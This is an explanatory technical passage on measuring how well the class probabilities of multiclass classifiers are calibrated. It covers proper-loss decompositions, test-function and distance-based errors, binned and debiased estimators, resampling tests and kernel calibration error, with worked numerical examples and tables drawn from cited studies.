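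The L1 error sums E|f_k(X) − r_k(f(X))| over classes, but it is not a class-wise measure, because r_k(f(X)) is the frequency of class k given the whole vector. If we conditioned on f_k(X) alone, each term would be zero for the six-row classifier.

### Splitting a proper loss

The squared distance has a practical attraction, because it is one component of the Brier score. Every proper loss has a component of this kind. Let ℓ(p, y) be the loss from predicting p when the label is y, and let

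S(p, q) = Σ_k q_k ℓ(p, k)

be the expected loss from predicting p when labels follow the distribution q. For a proper loss, S(p, q) is never below S(q, q). The difference

D(p, q) = S(p, q) − S(q, q)

is the extra loss from predicting p instead of the truth. The other part, S(q, q), is the loss that remains even for someone who predicts the true distribution. It is called the entropy of q and is larger when q is more spread out.

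Among the cases with prediction p, labels follow r(p), so the expected loss is S(p, r(p)), which equals D(p, r(p)) + S(r(p), r(p)). Averaging over predictions gives the decomposition that Bröcker derived for any number of classes:

E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = E[D(f(X), r(f(X)))] + E[S(r(f(X)), r(f(X)))].

The term with D is a calibration error. The other term is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration, which replaces every prediction p with r(p). No function g of the predictions could lower the loss further, because S(g(p), r(p)) is at least S(r(p), r(p)). The calibration error is therefore the loss that perfect recalibration would remove. Silva Filho and colleagues call the two terms calibration loss and refinement loss, and trace the split to Sanders's 1963 work on the Brier score.

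For the Brier score, S(p, q) works out as Σ_k p_k² − 2 Σ_k p_k q_k + 1. Subtracting S(q, q) = 1 − Σ_k q_k² leaves Σ_k (p_k − q_k)², the squared distance. For log loss, which is −log p_y, the same subtraction gives Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k), known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The table applies both to the six-row classifier, with natural logarithms:

| Rows | Brier score | Squared error | Remaining | Log loss | KL error | Remaining |
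|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 1.008 | 0.058 | 0.950 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.719 | 0.108 | 0.611 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.967 | 0.024 | 0.943 |
| All six | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.898 | 0.063 | 0.835 |

In row 1, for example, the actual distribution is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so the Brier loss after recalibration is 1 − 0.04 − 0.04 − 0.36 = 0.56. The squared error is the same in every row. The KL error is more than four times as large in rows 2 and 5 as in rows 4 and 6, because it is sensitive to relative errors in small probabilities. In rows 2 and 5, a class with a predicted probability of 0.1 never occurs.

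Berta and colleagues prove that no fixed proper loss has the L1 or L2 error as its calibration term. The L1 and L2 distances each have a kink at the prediction, wherever it is. Because a single entropy function determines D for all predictions, it would need a kink everywhere to produce either distance, which is impossible.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides the remaining loss into the part due to information that the classifier discards between the features and the prediction, and the part due to uncertainty that remains given all the features. For the ten cases in the opening section, the original classifier has a Brier score of 0.712. Of this, 0.195 comes from miscalibration, which is the only part that recalibration can remove. Another 0.067 comes from treating two distinguishable groups alike, and no classifier using those features could avoid the other 0.450.

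### Why a good score does not establish calibration

In the six-row example, miscalibration accounts for 0.02 of the Brier score of 0.54. Each class occurs a third of the time overall, so a classifier that always outputs (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is strongly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.667 and its log loss is 1.099, both worse than the scores of the six-row classifier, even though none of the six-row classifier's predicted vectors matches its conditional label distribution. The six-row classifier scores better because its predictions carry information about the labels, which lowers its Brier score by more than the 0.02 that miscalibration adds.

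Comparing the Brier score with its expected value under the classifier's predictions does not reveal the gap either. If the predictions were right, each would have an expected score of 1 − 0.36 − 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.54. The actual average is also 0.54 because the errors in different rows cancel.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration among the common mistakes. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives a reason to expect the problem in practice, since complex models can reach a low loss through high accuracy. A low score does limit the calibration error. Neither term in the split can be negative, so a Brier score of 0.02 guarantees a squared calibration error of at most 0.02. But this bound may not help in comparing models. A two-class model that is always right and always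 gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.02, all of it due to miscalibration. The six-row classifier has the same squared calibration error and a score 27 times as high.

Different proper losses can also rank the same two models differently. Suppose class 1 occurs in 99% of cases. A model that always outputs (1, 0) has a Brier score of 0.02, against 0.092 for one that always outputs (0.8, 0.2). Under log loss the order reverses, because the first model assigns zero probability to class 2, which sometimes occurs, so its loss is infinite. The calibration terms reverse as well, so separating them out still leaves the choice of which errors matter.

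### Test functions

Another way to express calibration error is to look for a pattern in the differences between labels and predictions. Let Y now stand for the one-hot label, and let w be a test function that takes a prediction vector and returns one weight for each class. For a class W of such functions, the error is

sup over w in W of E[w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))],

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Gopalan and colleagues, who supplied the "cat or dog" problem, call this weighted calibration and use it to put many notions of calibration in one framework.

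We can think of w as a betting strategy. For each class k, a ticket costs f_k(X) and pays 1 if the label is k. A bettor who sees the prediction buys w_k(f(X)) of these tickets, or sells them if the number is negative. The expectation is the bettor's average profit. If the classifier is strongly calibrated, every ticket has a fair price given the prediction vector, so no strategy based on that vector makes money on average.

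Now suppose that W contains every function whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Conditioning on the prediction replaces Y by r(f(X)), and therefore

E[w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))] = E[Σ_k w_k(f(X)) (r_k(f(X)) − f_k(X))] ≤ E[Σ_k |r_k(f(X)) − f_k(X)|].

The right-hand side is the L1 error. It is also the supremum over all bounded functions, because the strategy that buys one ticket wherever r_k is above f_k and sells one wherever r_k is below f_k achieves equality. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives this proof for two classes. For the six-row classifier, the best strategy buys class 1 and sells class 2 in rows 1, 4 and 5, does the opposite in the other rows, and makes 0.2 every time. The same argument gives other errors when the limit on the weights is different. For example, if the vector w(p) can have Euclidean length at most 1, the supremum is the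 L2 error.

W must be restricted. Widmann and colleagues show that if W contains all continuous functions, the error is either zero or infinite, because any function that gives a positive error can be doubled repeatedly, and the error doubles each time.

Restricting the class of test functions cannot increase the error. If the weight for each class may depend only on that class's own probability, the error is zero exactly when the classifier is class-wise calibrated. Confidence and top-label calibration correspond to other restricted classes. All three give zero for the six-row classifier, as do all linear and quadratic functions of the prediction vector. A cubic function can detect the miscalibration. If the weight for class 1 is (p_1 − p_2)(p_2 − p_3)(p_3 − p_1) and the other weights are zero, the average is 0.003. This value is small because the function never exceeds 0.03 in absolute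 value on the six predictions, so we can't compare it with the L1 error of 0.2. A richer class, the unit ball of a suitable kernel's function space, can detect any departure from strong calibration and is the basis of the kernel calibration error.

Gopalan and Hu interpret test functions as attempts to tell two worlds apart. In one, the labels are real, and in the other, each label is a random draw from the classifier's prediction. If the classifier is strongly calibrated, an observer who sees only predictions and labels can't distinguish the two worlds. Otherwise, the average total variation gives the best possible advantage. For the six-row classifier, an observer who sees one prediction and its label, equally likely to come from either world, can guess the world correctly with probability at most 0.55.

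### A tiny shift that changes everything

The average error can jump when the predictions barely change, which is a serious defect. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, a, which always has label 0, and b, which always has label 1. A predictor that gives label 1 a probability of 1/2 for both inputs is calibrated, so its error is zero. If the prediction for a drops to 1/2 − ε and the prediction for b rises to 1/2 + ε, where ε is tiny, the two inputs no longer share a prediction. The frequency of label 1 given the prediction is then 0 for a and 1 for b. The average total variation jumps from 0 to 1/2 − ε, and the L1 error over both classes is twice that.

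The proper-loss split explains the jump. With ε = 0.001, the shift barely changes the Brier score, from 0.5 to 0.498, but it changes the whole score from remaining loss to calibration error. This happens because the shifted predictions reveal the label completely, so a perfect recalibration would turn them into 0 and 1.

The example is contrived, but Błasiok and colleagues argue that neural networks can have a similar problem. Because their outputs rarely repeat, the label frequencies at each exact prediction may be far from that prediction even if a slight adjustment would make the network calibrated.

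Restricting the test functions removes the jump. The function that reveals the shifted predictor's miscalibration changes abruptly from −1 to 1 at a prediction of 1/2. The smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, uses only functions between −1 and 1 whose values at any two predictions differ by no more than the predictions themselves. The shifted predictor's smooth calibration error is at most ε/2. Gopalan and Hu prove that changing the predictions by some average amount changes this error by at most twice that amount.

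### Distance to calibration

Błasiok and colleagues also proposed a direct remedy. Instead of comparing each prediction with the label frequencies at that prediction, they look for the closest predictor that is calibrated. For K classes, the distance to calibration is

inf over strongly calibrated g of E[Σ_k |f_k(X) − g_k(X)|].

For two classes, the distance uses only the probability of label 1, which halves the number. On that scale, the shifted predictor is at distance ε, because the constant 1/2 is calibrated and only ε away. The distance never exceeds the L1 error on the same scale, because the recalibrated predictor r(f(X)) is calibrated and its average distance from f(X) is exactly the L1 error. Qiao (2026) notes in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that the distance changes by no more than the average change in the predictions.

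The nearest calibrated predictor need not resemble r(f(X)). Suppose the whole population is 30 days. A forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on 15 of them, and it rains on 9 of those days. On the other 15 the forecast is 60%, and it rains on 6. Each forecast differs from the observed frequency by 0.2, so the average error is 0.2. But forecasting 50% every day is calibrated and moves each forecast by only 0.1.

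Whether 0.1 is the smallest possible move depends on what the forecaster can observe. It is the smallest if there are only two kinds of day, one for each forecast. If every day is different, a smaller average move is enough. Suppose 6 dry and 4 rainy days stay at 40%, 6 rainy and 4 dry days stay at 60%, and the remaining 5 rainy and 5 dry days move to 50%. All three groups are now calibrated, and since only a third of the forecasts moved, each by 0.1, the average move is about 0.033. The forecasts and outcomes are identical in both situations, so predictions and labels alone don't determine the distance.

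For this reason, Błasiok and colleagues define two more versions that depend only on predictions and labels. The upper distance allows only corrections that are functions of the prediction, and equals 0.1 here. The lower distance allows any pairing of the existing predictions with calibrated ones, even if no function of the real inputs could produce it, and is at most about 0.033 here. For two classes, the upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower distance, and the smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of the lower distance. Gopalan and colleagues extend the lower distance to K classes. Terminology varies, and *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) calls the lower distance "distance to calibration".

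The original distance is hard to compute even when the full data distribution is known. Each calibrated predictor corresponds to a grouping of the inputs, so finding the nearest one means searching through groupings. Qiao proves that computing the exact distance is NP-hard in general, even with two classes, but gives an algorithm that approximates it in polynomial time for any fixed tolerance. With many classes, the number of samples needed also becomes an obstacle.

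Predictions can be unsafe to act on even when the distance to calibration is small, because a small distance means only that a small change would make the predictor calibrated. If the earlier shift is reversed, a, whose label is always 0, gets 1/2 + ε and b, whose label is always 1, gets 1/2 − ε. The distance to calibration is still ε. Suppose someone can bet on either label at a price of 1/2, with a payout of 1 for a correct bet. If they trust the predictions, they bet on label 1 for a and on label 0 for b, expecting to gain ε each time, but they lose 1/2 each time. The average error reflects this danger, since it is 1/2 + ε. For two classes and payoffs between 0 and 1, Gopalan and Hu report that the most anyone can lose by trusting the predictions, compared with the best rule based on them, lies between the square of the average error and twice the average error.

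## Estimating the gap by dividing the simplex into bins

The strong calibration error depends on the calibration function r, which we cannot observe directly in a test set because prediction vectors rarely repeat. The oldest remedy is to group nearby predictions and treat them as equal. In 1920, Hallenbeck sorted rain forecasts into ten ranges, or bins, and *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) notes that many studies of classifiers still use ten or fewer. For whole prediction vectors, the bins are regions of the simplex.

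### The histogram estimator

Divide the simplex into bins that do not overlap. For each bin b, let n_b be the number of test predictions that fall into it, f̄_b their average, and ȳ_b the average of their one-hot labels, which gives the class frequencies in the bin. The histogram estimate of the strong calibration error is

Σ_b (n_b / n) d(ȳ_b, f̄_b).

Suppose a bin holds 40 of 1,000 test predictions. The average prediction in the bin is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The three classes occur 24, 8 and 8 times among the labels, so the label frequencies are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The total variation distance between the two vectors is 0.1, so the bin adds 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004 to the estimate.

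For two classes the bins are usually intervals of equal width. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, extend this to any number of classes by cutting the simplex into pieces of equal volume. With three classes and m divisions per dimension, lines parallel to the sides cut the triangle into m² small triangles. With K classes there are m^(K−1) bins:

| Classes | Bins with m = 2 | Bins with m = 10 |
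|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 512 | 1 billion |
| 100 | about 6 × 10^29 | 10^99 |

With ten classes, a test set of 10,000 images can occupy at most 10,000 of the billion bins. Trained networks also spread their predictions very unevenly, so a few bins may hold most of the data while the rest hold one point or none.

The bins can instead be chosen using the predictions. Vaicenavicius and colleagues start with the whole simplex, find the class whose predicted probability varies most, and split the predictions at the mean of that probability. They repeat this within each part as long as it holds more than a chosen number of predictions, typically 1,000. Widmann and colleagues split at the median and keep at least five points in each bin. The number of bins then grows with n instead of growing rapidly with K, but the bins remain wide. Ten classes have nine free probabilities,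 and splitting the range of each one once takes 2^9 = 512 bins.

### Opposite errors in one bin

Wide bins can hide errors that cancel. In the six-row classifier, each vector is wrong by 0.1 in total variation. With m = 2, the triangle has four bins: one at each corner, where a single class has a probability above 0.5, and one in the middle. Rows 1 and 3 share the corner bin for class 3, and their residuals, (0.1, −0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0), average to zero. Rows 2 and 4 cancel in the same way in the corner for class 2, and rows 5 and 6 in the corner for class 1, so with unlimited data the estimate is zero. It is still zero with m = 3, because the same pairs share bins. With m = 4, all six vectors fall into different bins and the estimate reaches the true value of 0.1.

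This error always has the same direction. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that for any continuous, convex distance and any finite partition chosen without looking at the data, the estimate converges to a value at or below the true error as n grows. The proof compares the two quantities within a bin:

E[d(r(f(X)), f(X)) | f(X) in b] ≥ d(E[r(f(X)) | f(X) in b], E[f(X) | f(X) in b]).

The left side is the true average error in the bin, and the right side is the value the histogram converges to there. The inequality holds because the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average (Jensen's inequality).

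For total variation, the two sides are equal if no class has a probability that is too high in one part of the bin and too low in another. For squared distance, they are equal only if the residual is constant within the bin. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have the residual (0.1, −0.1, 0) and half have (0.3, −0.3, 0). The average total variation is 0.2, and the histogram estimate is also 0.2. But the average squared distance is 0.10, while the histogram estimate is 0.08.

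The binned estimate can miss almost all of the calibration error. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that, for any two-class model with continuous outputs and any choice of bins, there are data on which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. The binned error is zero because the predictions in each bin are too low half the time and too high the other half. The paper also measures the confidence calibration of VGG16, an image-recognition network, on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, after adjusting its confidences with a fitted curve. The estimated error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins.

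Finer bins remove the problem if there is enough data. Vaicenavicius and colleagues show that if r is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded), the estimate converges to the true error when n goes to infinity first and the bins shrink afterwards. The order matters because each new set of bins needs enough data to fill it.

### Too few points in a bin

With few points per bin, the estimated gap tends to be too large. Even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, the class frequencies among five cases in a bin will rarely equal the average of their predictions. Distances are never negative, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling out.

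For the squared distance, the size of this error is easy to derive. Suppose that the classifier is calibrated, and hold the predictions fixed. Each one-hot label y_i then has the mean f(x_i), and its expected squared distance from that mean is the case's expected Brier score, 1 − ||f(x_i)||², where ||f(x_i)||² is the sum of the squared probabilities. The labels are independent, so averaging over n_b points divides the expected squared gap by n_b:

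E||ȳ_b − f̄_b||² = (1/n_b) × (average of 1 − ||f(x_i)||² in bin b).

The bin's weight in the estimate is n_b/n, so n_b drops out. Every occupied bin contributes 1/n times its average of 1 − ||f||², however many points it holds. Adding up the bins gives an upward error of roughly

(number of occupied bins / n) × (mean of 1 − ||f(X)||²).

This is only approximate because a bin with two points counts as much in the sum as a bin with 200. Suppose a three-class test set has 10,000 points in 100 bins, and 1 − ||f||² averages about 0.5. The upward error is then about 0.005, a quarter of the six-row classifier's true squared error of 0.02. With 1,000 points in the same bins, it would be 0.05, more than twice the true error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) also concludes that, for large samples, the bias becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than n.

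In the extreme case, every point is alone in its bin. The class frequencies in the bin are then the one-hot label, and their total variation from the prediction is 1 minus the probability given to the true class. The estimate is therefore just the average probability the classifier puts on the wrong classes. If the classifier is calibrated, class k is the true one with probability f_k(X), so the expected estimate is the mean of 1 − ||f(X)||².

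Widmann and colleagues simulate ten-class predictions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors, with all ten parameters equal to 0.1. Most of these vectors put the bulk of their probability on one or two classes, as a trained network does. The mean of each squared probability is (0.1 × 1.1)/(1 × 2) = 0.055, so ten of them sum to 0.55, and a perfectly calibrated classifier scores 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. They also simulate two miscalibrated classifiers that output the same vectors but whose labels follow different rules. The table compares the true total variation errors, from their formulas, with the expected estimates when every point is alone:

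| Source of the labels | True error | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the prediction | 0 | 0.45 |
| Half drawn from the prediction, half always class 1 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Drawn uniformly, whatever the prediction | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The calibrated classifier's estimate equals the second classifier's true error, so we cannot tell from an estimate of 0.45 whether a classifier is perfectly calibrated or badly miscalibrated.

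Real partitions are rarely this extreme, because some points share bins. Splitting the 250 points in Widmann and colleagues' simulation at medians gives 32 bins of seven or eight points, and the formula then predicts that the squared distance will be overestimated by 32/250 × 0.45, or about 0.058. Their standard bins divide each class's range into ten intervals, and with these the calibrated classifier's estimate rises as the number of classes increases.

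The two errors are hard to tell apart in practice. By Jensen's inequality, splitting a bin in two can never lower the estimate on a given test set. The estimate can rise because the split separates residuals that had cancelled, or because it adds noise. The increase that Kumar and colleagues saw with more bins could therefore include some noise, unless the estimate corrects for it.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues observed both errors in a two-class simulation where the true error is known, using the logistic models from the opening section. For the two calibrated models, the estimates were close to zero but almost always too high. For a model with a true total variation error of about 0.56, some estimates were too high and others too low, and underestimation seemed more likely with more points per bin.

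### Subtracting the noise

Since the upward error has a known form, one can estimate it and subtract it. Meteorologists proposed such a correction for two classes, and Kumar and colleagues analysed how much it helps. Their version assumes a model with a finite number B of possible outputs, so that each output can have its own bin. If s_b is the output and ȳ_b the observed frequency of class 1, the debiased estimate of the squared error is

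Σ_b (n_b / n) [(s_b − ȳ_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)].

The subtracted term is the usual unbiased estimate of the variance of ȳ_b. Suppose a model outputs 0.3 for ten cases and four of them are in class 1. The squared gap is 0.01 and the subtracted term is 0.4 × 0.6/9, or about 0.027, so the bin contributes a negative amount. A gap of 0.1 is smaller than chance alone would typically produce with ten cases.

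Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, estimating the squared error to within half its value requires a number of samples proportional to B with the uncorrected estimator and to √B with the corrected one. Noise from every bin adds up in the uncorrected estimate, but in the corrected estimate it can be positive or negative, so much of it cancels across bins. In an experiment on class-wise calibration with CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates were much closer to the reference value than the uncorrected ones with 100 bins per class. With 10 bins the results were mixed, though the correction avoided very bad estimates.

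Lee and colleagues give a version for whole vectors and continuous predictions, which they use in a test that combines several bin sizes:

Σ_b (n_b / n) [||ȳ_b − f̄_b||² − (1/n_b²) Σ_{i in b} ||y_i − f(x_i)||²].

Expanding the first square shows why this works. It consists of products of the errors of every pair of points in the bin, including each point paired with itself. The correction removes the self-pairs and leaves

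Σ_b (1/(n n_b)) Σ_{i ≠ j in b} (y_i − f(x_i)) · (y_j − f(x_j)).

For a calibrated classifier, the errors of two different cases are independent and average zero, so their product averages zero too. If the classifier errs in the same direction throughout the bin, the products tend to be positive. The result then slightly underestimates the bin's squared error, by a factor of (n_b − 1)/n_b, but this matters little when testing whether the error is zero.

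The uncorrected estimate can even rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose both always give their predicted class a probability of 0.9, and every point is alone in its bin. One is right 90% of the time, so it is calibrated, and its expected squared estimate is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The other is always right, so it is miscalibrated, but its estimate is only 0.02, because its labels are more predictable than its probabilities imply and so produce less noise. Lee and colleagues prove that the same reversal occurs in a less extreme two-class example. When they simulated it with 10,000 points, their formula gave about 4,300 bins.

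Debiased estimates can still miss miscalibration. A point that is alone in its bin has no partner, so it contributes exactly zero. When every point is alone, the debiased estimate is therefore zero for all three of the simulated ten-class classifiers above, whether or not they are calibrated. Debiasing keeps a calibrated classifier from looking miscalibrated in this case, but the estimate can't detect real miscalibration either. Debiasing also doesn't undo the cancellation in wide bins, so the expected estimate for the six-row classifier in four bins is still about zero.

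The correction also depends on using the squared distance, because the noise has no equally simple formula for L1 or total variation. Kumar and colleagues propose a heuristic that involves redrawing each bin's class frequency from a bell curve centred on the observed one, measuring how much this raises the estimate on average, and subtracting the rise. It worked well in their experiments on predicted-class confidence, but they don't prove a guarantee for it. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds confidence intervals around a debiased squared estimate. The intervals are for the error in the k highest probabilities, and they depend on the bins, as the estimate does.

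### Redrawing the labels

Instead of correcting the estimate, we can compare it with the values it would take if the classifier were calibrated. Bröcker and Smith introduced a way to simulate such values for weather forecasts in 2007, called consistency resampling, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues apply it to whole prediction vectors. They draw n vectors at random, with replacement, from the classifier's predictions on the test set. For each drawn vector p, they draw a new label, which is class k with probability p_k, so the simulated data come from a calibrated classifier. They compute the histogram estimate on these data and repeat the procedure many times. The share of simulated estimates that are at least as large as the real one is an approximate p-value for the hypothesis that the classifier is calibrated.

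The comparison changes how the estimates for real networks look. Vaicenavicius and colleagues estimated the total variation error of the whole ten-class vector for three networks on the CIFAR-10 test set:

| Network | Accuracy | Equal-size bins: real labels | Equal-size bins: redrawn labels | Data-dependent bins: real labels | Data-dependent bins: redrawn labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 72.7% | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
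| DenseNet | 93.3% | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.007 |
| ResNet | 93.4% | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.007 |

With equal-size bins, LeNet's estimate is 0.219, nearly four times that of DenseNet or ResNet. But a calibrated classifier with LeNet's predictions would score 0.215, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so LeNet's estimate is little more than one standard deviation higher. LeNet's predictions are less confident, which produces more noise. The estimates for DenseNet and ResNet are lower, but far above what calibrated classifiers with their predictions would score. With data-dependent bins, LeNet's estimate falls to an eighth of its equal-size-bin value and becomes the lowest of the three.

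The excess over the simulated value barely changes with the choice of bins. It is 0.004 for LeNet under both schemes, and between 0.030 and 0.037 for the other networks. The excess is a better basis for comparing these networks than the raw estimates, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues conclude that comparing classifiers by raw estimates alone is unjustified. However, the excess does not measure the calibration error exactly, because residuals can still cancel within bins and the noise in a miscalibrated classifier's labels differs from the noise in the simulation.

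Unlike an error estimate, a p-value measures only the strength of the evidence against perfect calibration, which depends on both the size of the error and the size of the test set. A p-value may also be large because the bins are too wide. For example, the six-row classifier would usually pass this test with four bins, however much data there was.

When predictions are drawn with replacement, each simulated data set omits about 37% of the original predictions and repeats others. Copies of the same vector always share a bin, so the simulated data occupy fewer bins than the real data and contain less upward error. In the ten-class Dirichlet example, when each of the n real predictions has its own bin, the simulated data fill only about 0.63n bins. Their squared estimate averages about 0.63 × 0.45 ≈ 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the real data. A perfectly calibrated classifier would therefore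 appear miscalibrated, and in Widmann and colleagues' simulations the test rejected calibrated classifiers too often.

Keeping the original predictions and redrawing only the labels avoids this. Lee and colleagues point out that the real and simulated data are then interchangeable if the classifier is calibrated. With 19 simulated data sets and no ties, the real estimate is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so a test that rejects only when the real estimate is the highest has a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. Drawing the predictions with replacement doesn't guarantee this rate. In their simulations with the debiased statistic, both methods stayed close to 5%, which makes sense because that statistic averages zero for a calibrated classifier however many bins the predictions occupy.

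### Arrows on the simplex

A single number does not show where a classifier goes wrong or in which direction. For two classes, the usual picture is a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. Vaicenavicius and colleagues extend this to the simplex by drawing an arrow for each bin from the average prediction f̄_b to the observed class frequencies ȳ_b. The arrow shows the direction and size of the bin's average residual, and its colour shows how many predictions the bin holds.

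With m = 4, the diagram for the six-row classifier would have six arrows of equal length, parallel to the side of the triangle joining the corners for classes 1 and 2. The arrows for rows 1 and 3 would point at each other and meet at (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). With m = 2, all the arrows would have zero length.

The whole simplex can't be drawn for five or more classes, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged the CIFAR-10 classes into three groups. They drew the resulting triangle with 25 bins and then with 100, using 5 and 10 divisions per dimension. The diagrams supported the hypothesis of calibration less for DenseNet and ResNet than for LeNet, in line with the table above. Merging the classes also makes the bins easier to fill, but it hides any errors within a group.

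Long arrows need cautious reading because a bin with five predictions will often have one by chance. Vaicenavicius and colleagues left out any marks for this variation to keep the diagrams legible, but their two-class diagrams include bars that show the range in which 90% of the gaps fall when consistency resampling redraws the labels. The choice of bins affects the diagrams as well as the numerical estimates. Xenopoulos and colleagues plot a model that looks well calibrated when each bin has the same number of predictions, but miscalibrated for predicted probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9 when the bins have equal width.

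## Kernel tests of strong calibration

Binning treats predictions in the same bin as equal and predictions in different bins as unrelated. A kernel instead assigns each pair of predictions a degree of similarity, which avoids dividing the simplex into bins. In 2019, Widmann and colleagues used kernels to build a measure of strong calibration, along with tests that turn its value into a p-value.

### A degree of similarity

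The kernel in their experiments is

κ(p, q) = exp(−d(p, q)/ν),

where d is the total variation distance and ν, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity fades. Identical predictions have similarity 1, and distant ones have similarity close to 0. The vectors (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) are 0.2 apart, so with ν = 0.2 their similarity is exp(−1), or about 0.37.

The kernel also defines a family of test functions, which earlier served as betting strategies against the classifier. To build one, choose some reference predictions t_1, t_2, ... and attach a vector of stakes u_j to each:

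w(p) = Σ_j κ(p, t_j) u_j.

The bettor places roughly the stakes u_j when the prediction is near t_j and tapers them off further away. The squared size of such a strategy is

‖w‖² = Σ_i Σ_j κ(t_i, t_j) u_i · u_j.

A valid kernel never makes this sum negative. The strategies of size at most 1, together with the limits of such sums, form the unit ball of the kernel's function space. The kernel calibration error is the largest average profit in that ball:

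KCE = sup over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of E[w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))].

The limit on size stops a bettor from doubling the stakes forever, which made the error infinite when all continuous functions were allowed.

Widmann and colleagues define the measure more generally, using kernels whose values are K × K matrices, which can link the stakes on different classes. In their experiments, they multiply κ by the identity matrix, which gives the formulas here.

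### Comparing cases in pairs

A supremum over infinitely many functions looks hard to compute, but this one has a closed form. Let

μ(t) = E[κ(f(X), t) (Y − f(X))].

This is the average of label minus prediction, with each case weighted by its similarity to t. In the kernel's function space, the average profit of any strategy w equals the inner product of w with μ. Among strategies of size at most 1, the best one therefore points in the direction of μ, and its profit is the size of μ. Writing out the squared size gives

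KCE² = E[κ(f(X), f(X′)) (Y − f(X)) · (Y′ − f(X′))],

where (X′, Y′) is a second case drawn independently of the first.

The calibration function r does not appear in this formula. Given predictions p and q for the two cases, their errors average r(p) − p and r(q) − q. Because the cases are independent, the kernel-weighted product of the errors averages κ(p, q) (r(p) − p) · (r(q) − q). Each error is a very noisy estimate of the residual, but the noise averages out because it is independent between the two cases.

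Suppose one case has prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and label 1, and another has prediction (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and label 3. Their errors are (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) and (−0.6, −0.1, 0.7), with inner product −0.24 + 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.28. Multiplying by the similarity exp(−1) gives a pair term of about −0.103. If the second label were also 1, the inner product would be 0.22 and the pair term about 0.081.

A single pair provides almost no information, but the average over many pairs is informative. The two predictions above are rows 6 and 5 of the six-row classifier, whose residuals are exactly opposite. Pairs with one prediction from each of these rows average −0.02 × 0.37, or about −0.007. Pairs from the same row average +0.02, because their similarity is 1. Over all combinations of rows, KCE² is about 0.0016 and KCE is about 0.040. A wide bin weights rows with opposite residuals equally, so the residuals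 cancel. The kernel gives pairs with opposite residuals less weight than pairs from the same row, so the average stays positive.

The kernel error also avoids the jump that makes the average distance unstable. In the earlier example of two inputs with opposite labels, with ν = 0.2, a shift of ε = 0.001 raises the kernel error only to about 0.05, and the error falls smoothly to zero as ε shrinks.

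### When zero means calibrated

A strongly calibrated classifier has a kernel error of zero under any kernel, since no strategy makes a profit on average. Whether a kernel error of zero implies strong calibration depends on the kernel. If similarity is the inner product p · q, the test functions are all linear, and the six-row classifier has a kernel error of zero even though it isn't strongly calibrated.

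A kernel is universal if functions in its function space can approximate any continuous function on the simplex to within any tolerance at every point. The exponential kernel above and the Gaussian kernel are both universal. Widmann and colleagues prove that with a universal kernel, the error is zero only if the classifier is strongly calibrated.

Suppose the kernel error is zero. Then every function in the kernel's space has zero average profit, because it can be scaled down into the unit ball. Take any continuous function v and a function w in the space that is within ε/2 of it. The absolute values of a residual's entries sum to at most 2, so the average profits of v and w differ by at most ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, v also has zero average profit.

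If r(p) differed from p on a set of predictions with positive probability, some continuous function would have a positive expected inner product with the residual r(p) − p. To construct one, we can choose a fixed vector whose inner product with the residual is positive on a part of that set with positive probability, let the function equal that vector there and zero elsewhere, and smooth the edges to make it continuous. So if no continuous function has a positive expected inner product with the residual, the residual must be zero for almost every prediction.

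### Three estimators

h_ij denotes the pair term of test cases i and j. Widmann and colleagues give three estimators of KCE². The table shows their values for the six-row classifier, with ν = 0.2 and 250 test cases. The last column shows the standard deviation each estimate would have if the labels followed the predictions.

| Estimator | Formula | Average estimate (true value 0.0016) | Chance spread if calibrated |
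|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Σ_i Σ_j h_ij / n² | 0.0038 | about 0.001 |
| Unbiased, quadratic cost | average of h_ij over all pairs i < j | 0.0016 | about 0.001 |
| Unbiased, linear cost | average of h_12, h_34, h_56, ... | 0.0016 | about 0.017 |

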